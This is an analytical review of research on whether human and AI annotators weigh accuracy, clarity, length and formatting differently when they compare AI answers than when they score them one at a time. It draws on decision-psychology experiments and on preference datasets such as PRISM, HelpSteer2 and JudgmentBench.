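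Ratings of bets don't fall neatly between choice and matching. In both the 1988 paper and earlier work, probability dominated ratings as well as choices. Goldstein and Einhorn even found a stronger preference for the safer bet in ratings than in choices. Slovic and colleagues suggest that a scale from 0 to 100 looks like a probability, so people who use it give probabilities more weight.

Scale compatibility is probably a minor concern for ordinary scores of AI answers, because a score from 1 to 7 doesn't share its units with accuracy, clarity or harmlessness. It would matter more if the interface displayed a number next to each answer, such as an automatic fact-checking score, because annotators might lean on that number more when they also rate with a number. Even then the effect may be modest. Fischer and Hawkins found that in decisions without risk, scale compatibility had a much weaker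 effect than whether the task was qualitative or quantitative.

### Telling options apart or making them equal

In *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, Fischer, Carmon, Ariely and Zauberman focus on the purpose of the task rather than the form of the response. Their task-goal hypothesis is that the primary attribute gets more weight when people try to tell options apart than when they try to make them equal. Someone telling two options apart looks for the difference that matters most, while someone making them equal has to consider both differences, because one must make up for the other.

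Some tasks, such as choice-based matching, have the form of choice but the purpose of matching. In choice-based matching, a person makes a series of choices while the researcher adjusts one value until the options are equally good. If the form of the response were decisive, the primary attribute should get as much weight as in ordinary choice. The task-goal hypothesis implies that it should get less if people know that the aim is to make the options equally good. The paper, which covers choice-based matching among other tasks, reports three studies that strongly support the hypothesis.

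The hypothesis also accounts for strength-of-preference judgments. People give a number for how much better A is than B, but their goal is still to tell the two apart.

The hypothesis is less definite for ratings, because a rating can serve either purpose or neither. An annotator who sees two answers and knows that the higher score wins is telling them apart, while one who rates unrelated answers one at a time is judging how good each one is. On this view, what annotators think their scores are for could matter as much as the scale.

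Selart proposed another explanation, structure compatibility, which makes a firmer prediction about ratings. To fill in a blank, a person has to weigh the difference on one attribute against the difference on the other. Neither choosing nor rating requires this, so people can neglect the secondary attribute in both tasks. Ratings should therefore show about as strong a prominence effect as choices.

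Selart also expected people to weigh both attributes more carefully when the options differed only slightly. In the 1996 experiments, the effect was weaker when two treatments were 5 points apart in effectiveness than when they were 40 points apart. In the first two experiments, this happened even though the trade-off between effectiveness and pain relief was nearly the same in both sets of pairs. Noise could also explain the weaker effect, because small differences are easy to misjudge.

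### What people did when they rated options

The explanations differ most on ratings, and several experiments have compared ratings with choices. The table shows the share of responses that favoured the option better on the primary attribute or, in the last row, the earlier payment.

| Experiment | How people saw the options they rated | Choice | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montgomery and colleagues, 1990 | On separate pages | 70% | 53% |
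| Montgomery and colleagues, 1990 | Side by side | 70% | 60% |
| Montgomery, Selart and colleagues (1994), in *The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy* | Four together | 65% | 64% |
| Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals* | In pairs | 65% | 63% |
| Slovic and colleagues, delayed payments | One at a time | 75% | 76% |

The 1994 experiment addressed a suspected problem with the 1990 one. Students who rated two options side by side might have silently chosen one and then given it the higher score. Montgomery and colleagues therefore added two slightly different options to each pair, hoping that having four would make a silent choice harder. Seventy-two students worked through eight problems. Half chose an option, and half rated each option from 0 to 100. The expected difference between choices and ratings didn't appear.

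With four options, random answers would have given each 25%. The option that was better on the primary attribute got 65% in choice and 64% in ratings, while the option that a separate group had matched to it got 17% and 21%. So the prominence effect was strong in both tasks. But some raters may have settled on a favourite before scoring, since they could see all four options at once.

A third of the students thought aloud while they worked. Choosers said much less about the two matched options than raters did. Choosers talked more about the option they went on to prefer, while raters talked more about the other one. Choosers also drew a sharper contrast between the two, as the restructuring explanation implies. But if restructuring were the whole cause, raters should have shown a weaker prominence effect, and they didn't.

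With 36 people in each task, the experiment could easily have missed a true gap of several points. The 1999 figures have a different weakness. The 32 students first matched pairs of treatments that differed in the probability of success and in how well they worked or relieved pain. They then saw the pairs again with their own values filled in, chose one treatment from each pair, and immediately rated one of the two. They rated the other when the pair appeared again. Anyone who had just chosen a treatment would want to give it a rating that fit the choice, so the close agreement between choices and ratings is not very surprising.

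The experiment on delayed payments is harder to dismiss. Slovic and colleagues offered imaginary choices such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When 169 students chose between the payments and put a price on each, they chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. Unlike choosing, pricing requires people to give a dollar figure and consider each payment separately. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers had another 184 students choose between the payments and rate the attractiveness of each from 0 to 20. These students favored the earlier payment equally often when choosing and when rating. Only 11% of their answers were reversals, compared with 52% for choosing and pricing.

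These students also did both tasks, so they may have tried to be consistent. But the students who set prices had the same opportunity and contradicted themselves half the time. The experiment doesn't establish that people consider delay more important than money, so it is only indirect evidence on prominence. But it does show that considering options one at a time need not change preferences.

In another part of the 1999 paper, Selart and colleagues measured the weights in ratings directly. Each student matched pairs of treatments and rated 25 single treatments, one for each combination of five levels of effectiveness and five levels of pain relief. Among students who rated ordinary treatments, effectiveness weighed 1.85 times as much as pain relief in matching and 4.25 times as much in ratings. $\theta$ therefore fell from about 0.54 in matching to 0.24 in ratings, a ratio of 0.44. This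 change is as large as the one between choice and matching in the pollution problem.

The exact figure means little because only 12 students contributed to this comparison, and a single student who gives one attribute almost no weight can change an average of ratios a lot. Selart and colleagues also had to drop four students from this group because pain relief had no positive influence on their ratings. If those students were ignoring pain relief, leaving them out made the effect look smaller than it was.

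A second group was told that each treatment worked in only 25% of cases. It gave effectiveness 1.52 times the weight of pain relief in matching and 2.32 times in ratings. Ratings again favoured the primary attribute, though perhaps less strongly.

Together, these experiments suggest that ratings also show the prominence effect. That counts against explaining the effect entirely by a need for reasons or by restructuring. It is less clear whether the effect is weaker in ratings than in choices, as Fischer and Hawkins found, or equally strong, as most of the Swedish experiments suggest. Most of those experiments were small, and in nearly all of them people could see the options together while rating them.

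### Seeing an option alone

Scoring AI answers usually differs from comparing them in two ways. The annotator gives a rating instead of a choice, and may also see only one answer at a time. Seeing answers one at a time can change preferences even if the kind of response stays the same.

Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that an attribute loses weight when people see an option alone and can't tell whether its value is good or bad. In one example, Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they can tell that a torn cover is bad.

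The two answers about ibuprofen could produce the same pattern. An annotator who reads answer B alone can see at once that it is clear, but may not notice that it leaves something out. The omission becomes obvious when answer A is beside it. Accuracy would therefore count for more in the comparison than in the scores, even if the annotator considered it equally important in both.

Such a result would look like a prominence effect but have a different cause, and with other attributes the gap could disappear or reverse. Suppose annotators care most about harmlessness and one answer contains plainly dangerous instructions. They can recognise the danger without seeing a second answer. If the secondary attribute, such as completeness, is harder to judge alone, then seeing two answers together would mainly help annotators judge that attribute. Evaluability would then work against the prominence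 effect.

The 1990 experiment provides some direct evidence. Students perceived the differences between attribute values as smallest when the options were on separate pages. This held for both the primary and secondary attributes, as one would expect if separating the options makes all differences harder to judge. Some of the problems probably involved quantities that mean little in isolation, such as the yearly number of traffic casualties under a safety programme.

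The experiments in which separate presentation did no harm mostly used attributes that were easy to judge. Most people have some idea of what $1,600 is worth and how long five years is. Effectiveness and pain relief had scales with labelled end points, and each student rated 25 treatments, enough to learn what counted as a high score. Evaluability could therefore explain why these results differ from those of the 1990 experiment, though none of the experiments varied how easy the attributes were to judge.

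One result from Selart's dissertation does not fit easily with the idea that presenting options separately has a general effect. One group of students chose between two options, a second accepted or rejected single options, and a third rated single options. All three groups favoured the primary attribute, and showing the options together did not strengthen that preference.

Annotators who have scored hundreds of answers bring their own standards to the task. Even without a second answer to compare, they may know roughly how long a good answer is or how careful medical advice usually sounds. But they can't learn from other questions which facts this answer gets wrong or leaves out. Written guidelines could help with some attributes by describing what a high score looks like, as the labelled scales did for the medical treatments.

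### How large a gap to expect

In the experiments in the table, choices favoured the most important attribute by 0 to 17 points more than ratings did. The average gap between choice and matching in the 1988 problems was 38 points. Comparisons and scores of AI answers should therefore differ less than choice and matching do. If the most important attribute is hard to judge alone, the gap should be smaller when annotators score answers side by side than when they score them separately. If that attribute is easy to judge alone and the others are not, there may be no gap, or scores may favour it more than comparisons do.

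No experiment has measured how much the weights differ between comparing and scoring AI answers, but a small difference would be enough to change some labels. The two ibuprofen answers tie when clarity counts two thirds as much as accuracy. If clarity's weight relative to accuracy were 10% lower in comparisons than in scoring (a ratio of 0.9), annotators who give clarity about 0.67 to 0.74 times the weight of accuracy when scoring would score B higher but pick A in a comparison. Those who give clarity more weight than that when scoring would prefer B both times.

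## Which quality counts as the most important when people compare AI answers?

Suppose clarity has 0.8 times the weight of accuracy when annotators score answers, and 0.64 times when they compare them. If accuracy is the primary attribute, clarity's relative weight in comparisons is 0.8 times its relative weight in scores (0.64/0.8), which is a prominence effect. If clarity is primary, accuracy's relative weight rises from 1.25 in scores to 1.56 in comparisons, a ratio of 1.25, which is the opposite of a prominence effect. The same data can therefore support or contradict the prediction, depending on which attribute is primary. To test the prediction, researchers need to know which quality annotators consider more important, and they can't learn this from the choices they want to explain.

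### What annotators are told to put first

The production-engineer problem specified which attribute mattered more, and guidelines for annotators can do the same. OpenAI asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Someone who picked a helpful but slightly inaccurate answer would have favoured the primary attribute in the training data and a secondary one in the evaluation.

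Other researchers let annotators decide which qualities matter. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and to imagine how happy they would be with each answer as users. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Researchers using data like these can't identify a primary attribute from the instructions.

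Clear instructions may also fail to produce the intended judgment. Hosking and colleagues asked a second group of crowd workers to look for ten kinds of error, judge each kind separately, and check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt, which should look irrelevant but no less factual than the others. The crowd workers marked these answers as less factual too, probably because a bad first impression affected their other judgments. Annotators who sincerely try to put accuracy first may make the same mistake.

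The second group also gave overall scores, and these correlated with almost every type of error more strongly than the first group's scores. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for errors changes what people pay attention to when they score. That is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the second group's scores were compared with their own error marks and the first group's with other people's. People tend to agree with themselves more than with others, which could make the second group's correlations stronger even if the checklist had no influence on them.

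### The reasons people give afterwards

PRISM is the largest source of annotators' own accounts of why they chose an answer. Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote a prompt, read up to four answers from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated answer counted as their choice. After the conversation, they rated how important various reasons were for choosing it, from 1 to 100.

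| Reason for choosing the answer | Average importance |
| --- | --- |
| Well written and coherent (fluency) | 82.5 |
| Helpful and relevant | 82.5 |
| Factual and informative | 79.3 |
| Safe | 72.1 |
| Reflected the participant's values | 66.9 |
| Covered several viewpoints | 66.0 |
| Creative and inspiring | 62.1 |

No quality stands out as the most important. Fluency and helpfulness tie for first place, with factuality only three points behind. Individual participants could still have had strong priorities that the averages don't show. If half the participants rated fluency 100 and factuality 60, and the other half did the reverse, both would average 80. Helpfulness is also a poor candidate for the most important quality because it overlaps with the others. An answer with serious mistakes isn't very helpful, so annotators can't trade accuracy against helpfulness as easily as against clarity.

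Another problem is that the prominence effect depends on which quality people believe is most important, but Kirk and colleagues asked what influenced a particular choice. Someone can believe that safety matters most and truthfully report that it played little part in a choice. Participants gave safety an average of 85.1 when rating how well their chosen answer had performed, but only 72.1 when rating it as a reason for their choice. Presumably most of the answers were safe, so safety rarely gave people a reason to prefer one of them.

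The subjects of the conversations matter too. About 60% of the conversations were meant to concern the participant's values or a controversial topic. Accuracy might rank higher among people asking about medicines or tax forms.

### Can people tell why they chose?

These reports are useful only if people know their own reasons. Wu tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026) by secretly swapping answers. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After each of ten comparisons, they saw one answer alone, labeled as their choice, and explained why it was better. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected.

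Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In one case, a participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Explanations like this were no shorter than genuine ones and took no less time to write, so developers couldn't use length or timing to filter them out.

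In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the explanation fitted the answer that the participant had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. It fitted the swapped-in answer in 21% of cases and was too vague to fit either in particular in 35.5%. (Language models sorted the explanations, with manual checks.) Of the 111 undetected cases with a traceable explanation, 62% therefore still reflected the original choice, so it would be wrong to conclude that people invent 91% of their reasons. Some participants may also have noticed a swap without mentioning it, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation during or after the task.

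Many of the choices may also have been close. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely more than chance. People who hardly preferred one answer to the other would have little reason to remember which they picked. Wu did not test how often people overlook a swap when one answer is clearly better.

Other evidence suggests that people do have some insight into their preferences. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports one experiment on moral dilemmas and another on films, with about 450 people in each. After making a choice, participants saw a model's guesses about the preferences it revealed, such as a taste for emotional films, and could correct them. The corrections helped the model predict participants' other choices. This would be unlikely if people simply made up their reasons, though neither experiment involved comparing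 AI answers.

Even honest reports of what matters most are a problem if people fit them to their choices. If annotators tossed a coin to choose between an accurate answer and a clear one, then said they cared most about whichever quality their pick was better on, every choice would favour the "primary" attribute even though nobody had weighed the two qualities. Slovic's ten pairs have a milder version of this weakness.

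### Working backwards from the choices

Researchers can also look directly for what the winning answers have in common. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned the difference between the two answers in each pair into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network to break it down into 32 recurring features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. They had a language model describe the features in words, then estimated how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning when both answers are equally long.

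The results differ a great deal between datasets. On LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In the Anthropic dataset that Wu used, going along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing them lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. People also differ within a dataset. In Community Alignment, a collection of conversations about values, prose did much worse than bullet points overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred prose.

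Accuracy had little chance of ranking first in this analysis because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding. They did this partly because their numerical summary of a text is unlikely to capture whether it is correct.

They also warn that a feature that predicts which answer wins may not be the reason it wins. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Annotators were probably penalising irrelevance rather than environmentalism, because many of these answers raised the subject where it didn't belong, for instance when the user wanted ideas for a formal outfit.

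Hosking and colleagues instead estimated the weight of each fault from ratings, by comparing one group's scores for 900 answers with the errors that a second group had found in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Harmfulness and poor fluency had no measurable weight, but fewer than 1% of the answers had either fault. This rarity may explain why fluency had no measurable effect here, although it is one of the main reasons people give for their choices in PRISM.

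Factual errors may have a low weight because people don't notice them, rather than because they don't care about accuracy. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer in different tones and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which crowd workers and the researchers each found factual errors.

| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
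| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If all the errors that crowd workers reported were real, they caught about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary answers and 9% in assertive ones. An annotator who took off one point for every error they noticed would take off an average of 0.57 points per actual error in cautious answers and 0.09 in assertive ones. Accuracy would seem to count about six times as much in cautious answers, even though the annotator cared about it equally in both. The percentages are rough because the 300 answers were split among five tones, but the gap is large.

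Even if a study overcame all these problems and found that clarity counted 0.64 times as much as accuracy in comparisons, it couldn't show that comparisons overweight accuracy. Annotators who weight clarity 0.64 times as much as accuracy in every task would make the same choices in comparisons as annotators who weight it 0.8 times as much when scoring and 0.64 times as much when comparing. To tell the two groups apart, researchers need the weights from a second task, such as scoring the same answers.

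The recovered weights aren't a good way to identify the primary attribute either. Whether accuracy outweighs formatting depends on the units, because one factual error has no natural equivalent in bullet points. The ratio of weights between two tasks avoids this problem because the units cancel out. Chance has also probably inflated the largest estimated weight in a set of comparisons, so that attribute's weight will tend to be smaller in any new measurement, even in another set of comparisons. A researcher who used the largest weight to pick the primary attribute and then measured that attribute's weight in scores could find a prominence effect where none exists.

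### Length, formatting and confidence

The best-documented biases in comparisons of AI answers concern features that annotators can see at a glance. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined almost 50,000 human votes from LMArena. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold type appeared in 8% of winners and 5% of losers.

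These figures don't show that people vote for length or lists themselves, because longer answers may contain more useful information and better models may format their answers more carefully. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of format by making pairs of answers that differed in nothing else. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as an AI judge, favoured the version with bold type about 90% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. They ran this test only on AI models, so it doesn't measure how strongly people would react.

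People show little sign of considering length important. When PRISM participants could add their own wishes for AI models, several asked for short, concise or even blunt answers. Yet longer answers received somewhat higher ratings, even though the models had instructions to write only about 50 words. People seem to reward something different from what they say they want, as they would if length attracted their attention without being valued.

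Formatting is less clear-cut, because a preference for lists is not always a bias. One annotator in Community Alignment chose an answer about a cycling route because the list made the route easier to read and understand, and many people value that clarity.

These biases are not yet evidence of a prominence effect, because the studies don't show that annotators consider length or formatting most important, or give them more weight in comparisons than in other tasks. Similar biases appear in scores. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers gave longer answers higher scores until the answers became repetitive. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with the overall score (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation), although better answers may simply sound more assertive.

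Salience could hide a real prominence effect. If seeing two answers side by side made annotators pay more attention to both accuracy and length, a short, accurate answer might beat a longer, less accurate one no more often than their scores suggest. A test would have to use answers of similar length and format, or measure how much each feature affects the choice.

### Asking before anyone chooses

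In the psychology experiments, the cleanest way to measure importance was to ask about it separately, as Slovic did with the pilot group in the baseball study. PRISM participants similarly completed a survey before they saw any answers, rating from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that it is important for an AI model to be factual, well written, helpful and so on.

Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all had average importance ratings between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, with wide disagreement. The survey therefore separates qualities that nearly everyone wants from one that divides people, but it doesn't identify a primary attribute, because Kirk and colleagues let participants rate everything as highly important. Slovic's students, by contrast, had to set priorities by dividing 100 points between two attributes.

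The survey answers were also only weakly related to the reasons the same people gave after their conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations. People may find it hard to state their priorities in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. The models may not have offered what people wanted, or a quality people valued may have been irrelevant to the conversation, as safety is to most questions about cooking.

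Researchers could make irrelevance less of a problem by asking about particular prompts. Someone who wants a birthday poem and someone who wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets need different things, even if both agree that AI models should be factual. Annotators could read the prompt and divide 100 points between accuracy and clarity before seeing any answers, or a separate group could do this. Their priorities may still depend on how much is at stake, since a wrong date in an aside matters less than a missing drug interaction.

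For medical and other factual questions, it is most reasonable to assume that accuracy matters most, since a clear explanation of the wrong dose helps nobody, but this assumption rests more on common sense than on data. For poems, advice and political discussions, none of these studies gives a comparable reason to rank any one quality first. If people favoured different qualities when comparing such answers than when scoring them, researchers would have found that the format matters, but they could not yet call it a prominence effect.

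## Do comparisons and scores of the same AI answers favour different qualities?

When people or AI judges both compare and score the same answers, the two tasks often produce different winners. It is much less clear that the tasks favour different qualities, because most studies recorded which answer won but didn't measure how accurate, clear or complete each answer was.

### How often the winner changes

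Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers compared the answers in each pair and could call them equal. Another thirteen scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgment. For each task, Bansal and colleagues combined three people's judgments into one verdict on each pair.

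The two verdicts differed for 59.4% of the pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one of the tasks, as a regrouping of their figures shows:

| Verdicts from the two tasks | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Comparing and scoring both produced a winner for 41.5% of the pairs, and the winners differed in about 34% of those. Random verdicts would differ about half the time.

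The 45% with a single tie are weak evidence of how people weigh qualities, because the number of ties depends on the form. In their printed examples, Bansal and colleagues round the average of three ratings to a whole number, so 5.67 and 6.33 both become 6. People filling in the comparison form were asked to use the "equal" option sparingly. Ratings produced ties for 41% of pairs and comparisons for 31%.

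Some disagreement would occur even if both groups did the same task. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the comparisons and the ratings agree about 63% of the time, so people doing different tasks agreed about as well as people doing the same task. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second pools three people on both sides, which should remove some noise and raise agreement. This pooling may hide a real difference between the tasks, but the headline figure of 59.4% doesn't establish one.

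Noise could even explain the outright contradictions. If both tasks reflected the same preference but each verdict was independently wrong 22% of the time, the verdicts would contradict each other in 34% of cases (2 × 0.22 × 0.78). That error rate is plausible for answers this similar. The two answers' ratings differed by an average of only 1.28 points when the tasks contradicted each other, compared with 1.58 points when they agreed. A single person's rating differed from the pooled rating of the same answer by almost as much, 1.08 points on average. However, a small change in the weights people give different qualities would also reverse mostly close pairs, so the small gap fits either explanation.

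### Accuracy in one task, density in the other?

The study's abstract reports that in one case people rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one when they compared the two. If accuracy was the primary attribute, the prominence effect would predict this result.

The examples that Bansal and colleagues print in full don't support this. In one, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people and the word "peeling". Neither answer followed the instruction. One was short, and the other told a story about two people sharing an orange. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the story, and one of those two found the short answer boring. The people who scored the story by itself listed the rules it had broken and gave it 2 out of 7, while the short answer got 4. In another example, the people who compared two summaries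 of a text about a video game all chose the more detailed one. Those who scored that summary noticed that it had copied its source and rated it a point lower than the other.

In both cases the comparison favoured the denser answer and the ratings didn't. If following the instruction was the primary attribute, the first example contradicts the prediction. But a few examples can't support a conclusion in either direction. Bansal and colleagues collected explanations for only 50 instructions and printed six of them, and different people explained the ratings and the comparisons. In another of the printed cases, the disagreement depends on the difference between ratings of 6 and 7, both of which are high.

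The full set of 500 pairs shows no sign that length caused the disagreements. The answers people preferred in comparisons and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise steadily with length. But all the answers were short, so a preference for longer ones would have been hard to detect.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which annotators saw both answers and scored each from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different winner than separate scores did. Putting the answers side by side thus seems to have changed the results as much as switching from ratings to choices did, which is consistent with the evaluability hypothesis. But we can't tell how much of the 58% is noise without knowing how often two sets of separate scores would disagree.

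Their experiment with reward models provides better evidence of a systematic difference. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its scores. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. People judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When they judged by scoring, the score-trained model's picks were ahead by 0.7 points.

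If comparisons were just a cleaner measure of the same preferences, the comparison-trained model should have done better under both methods. The reversal was clearer with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and a different type of reward model. The comparison-trained model led by 3.4 points in comparisons, and the score-trained model led by 5.7 points in scores. A reversal also appeared when Bansal and colleagues converted the scores into pairs before training, so the form of the training data wasn't the cause. Reward models do seem to learn different things from the two tasks, at least when GPT-3.5 supplies the feedback. The difference is still unexplained, but it could come from different weights on accuracy and clarity, or from patterns in GPT-3.5's judgements that appear only when it sees two answers at once.

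### Scores, choices and reasons from the same people

To find out which qualities matter in each task, researchers need scores for the separate attributes as well as an overall verdict. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has both. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first scored two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The same annotators then said which answer was better and by how much, and wrote down why.

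The preferences largely match the scores, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. People may weigh the same qualities in the same way when they score and when they choose. But someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 may also choose the first to stay consistent. HelpSteer2 has no second group that could show how strong this effect is, unlike Slovic and colleagues' experiment on delayed payments.

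Choices can also differ from scores when the scores are equal. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the pooled preference still favoured one answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons pick up finer differences. They may be right, but annotators had no option to call a tie, and pooling can make random choices look like agreement. The pooled preference is the average of the three most similar preferences, rounded to a whole number. Suppose annotators who see no difference choose at random which answer to call "slightly better". At least three would agree 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% of the time with four, and always with five. Since the plan was for three to five annotators per pair, random choices alone could produce a figure like 45.5%.

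The guidelines make the data harder still to use as a test. When choosing between answers, annotators had to put instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and go with the higher priority when two conflicted. This gives researchers a stated order of importance, which most datasets lack, but following it would produce much the same choices as the prominence effect. If correctness counted for more in these choices than in the helpfulness scores, the guidelines would be enough to explain the difference.

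The guidelines also reserved "slightly better" for pairs in which both answers followed instructions equally well and were equally correct. About a third of the pooled preferences were slight. If annotators followed the guidelines, clarity and formatting decided those pairs. Once a developer reduces the grades to a binary signal, a pair decided by formatting looks the same as one decided by a serious mistake.

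The written reasons follow the official priorities fairly well. When a language model sorted them, 61% discussed correctness or completeness, 30% coherence or clarity, 24% length and 8% complexity. Helpfulness came up in 78%, and style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness, in only 6%. But how often people mention a quality is a poor measure of its weight. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, so the two answers rarely differed much in coherence and annotators seldom had reason to mention it. People also defended many of Wu's swapped answers as their own choice, which is another reason for caution. Annotators explained only their preferences, so we can't tell from the reasons whether their priorities changed between tasks.

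Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of label. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer, a model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0% right, and the best model trained only on preferences got 92.7%. Similar results are to be expected, because the annotators gave both labels in one sitting. The benchmark might have revealed a large difference in the qualities the two kinds of label favour, but it isn't designed to pit accuracy against clarity.

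A researcher could use the attribute scores for a more detailed comparison than the correlation with helpfulness allows. They could estimate how strongly differences in correctness and coherence predict the difference in helpfulness scores, do the same for the preference, and compare the weight of correctness relative to coherence in the two estimates. The guidelines and the order of the tasks would still make the result harder to interpret. A successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), covers a wider range of tasks and languages.

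### Lawyers who compared and lawyers who used a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, separates the tasks better. In it, 51 practising lawyers judged legal work by Claude Opus 4.6, such as client emails and draft arguments. The model wrote three versions of each piece at different levels of quality, following instructions to be more or less thorough, precise, clear and so on. The lawyers alternated between methods from one assignment to the next, either comparing the three versions in pairs or scoring each with a rubric, a list of specific points that earn or lose marks.

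The comparisons matched the intended order of quality in 66.9% of pairs, and the rubric scores matched it in 54.2%, with ties counting as half. Comparing took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring took 4.7.

These figures can't show whether comparisons overweight the most important quality, because Yang and colleagues raised or lowered all the qualities together, so neither answer in a pair was better on that quality but worse on a secondary one. A rubric also differs from an ordinary rating because its author decides in advance how many marks each point is worth, while a lawyer giving an overall score has to weigh the qualities personally.

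The lawyers' comparisons may also have been less noisy than the scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that annotators agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating. Noise pulls percentages towards 50, so noisier scores would appear to favour the better answer less, even if people cared about the same things in both tasks.

Length could also explain the lawyers' results. In 99.3% of the pairs, the version meant to be better was also longer, so the figures could equally mean that comparisons favoured the longer answer about 13 points more often than rubric scores did. Yang and colleagues then asked 12 of the lawyers to revisit 300 pairs they had already compared. The excellent version was unchanged, but the weaker one was replaced with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent version won 43.7% of these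 comparisons, down from 70.3% originally.

Yang and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the excellent version's original advantage to length, assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Length and substance are hard to separate, since a longer legal memo may well cover more issues, and the new versions may have been better in ways other than length. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that lawyers with a median of ten years' experience relied on length or something closely tied to it.

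One would expect this kind of result if eye-catching features drive comparisons. But Yang and colleagues repeated only the comparisons with the longer versions, not the rubric scoring, so their result doesn't show that comparisons give length more weight than scores do. The rubric scores might have shifted just as much.

### The same words, read or heard

Whether people read or hear two answers can also change which one wins, even when the method of judging stays the same. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers. One group of crowd workers read the answers, and another heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Everyone scored both answers on a hidden scale from 1 to 100 and then picked a winner or called a tie.

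About nine readers and nine listeners scored each answer. The two groups' average scores favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is hardly better than chance. Longer answers got higher scores in both groups, but length mattered about 40% more to readers. When explaining their preferences, readers more often mentioned detail, while listeners more often mentioned the user and whether the answer helped.

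Since both groups did the same tasks, the study can't test for a prominence effect. But it does show that two groups can disagree this much about identical words without one choosing and the other scoring, so the 34% of contradictions in Bansal and colleagues' data may not all come from that difference. Readers and listeners also seem to have attended to somewhat different qualities, which suggests that how people take in an answer matters as well as what they are asked about it. A listener, for instance, can't tell how long an answer is until it ends.

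### AI judges and irrelevant features

Developers often use AI judges instead of people, and researchers have controlled the answers more tightly in studies of these judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features that should be irrelevant affect comparisons more than scores. It used four open-weight models as judges, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

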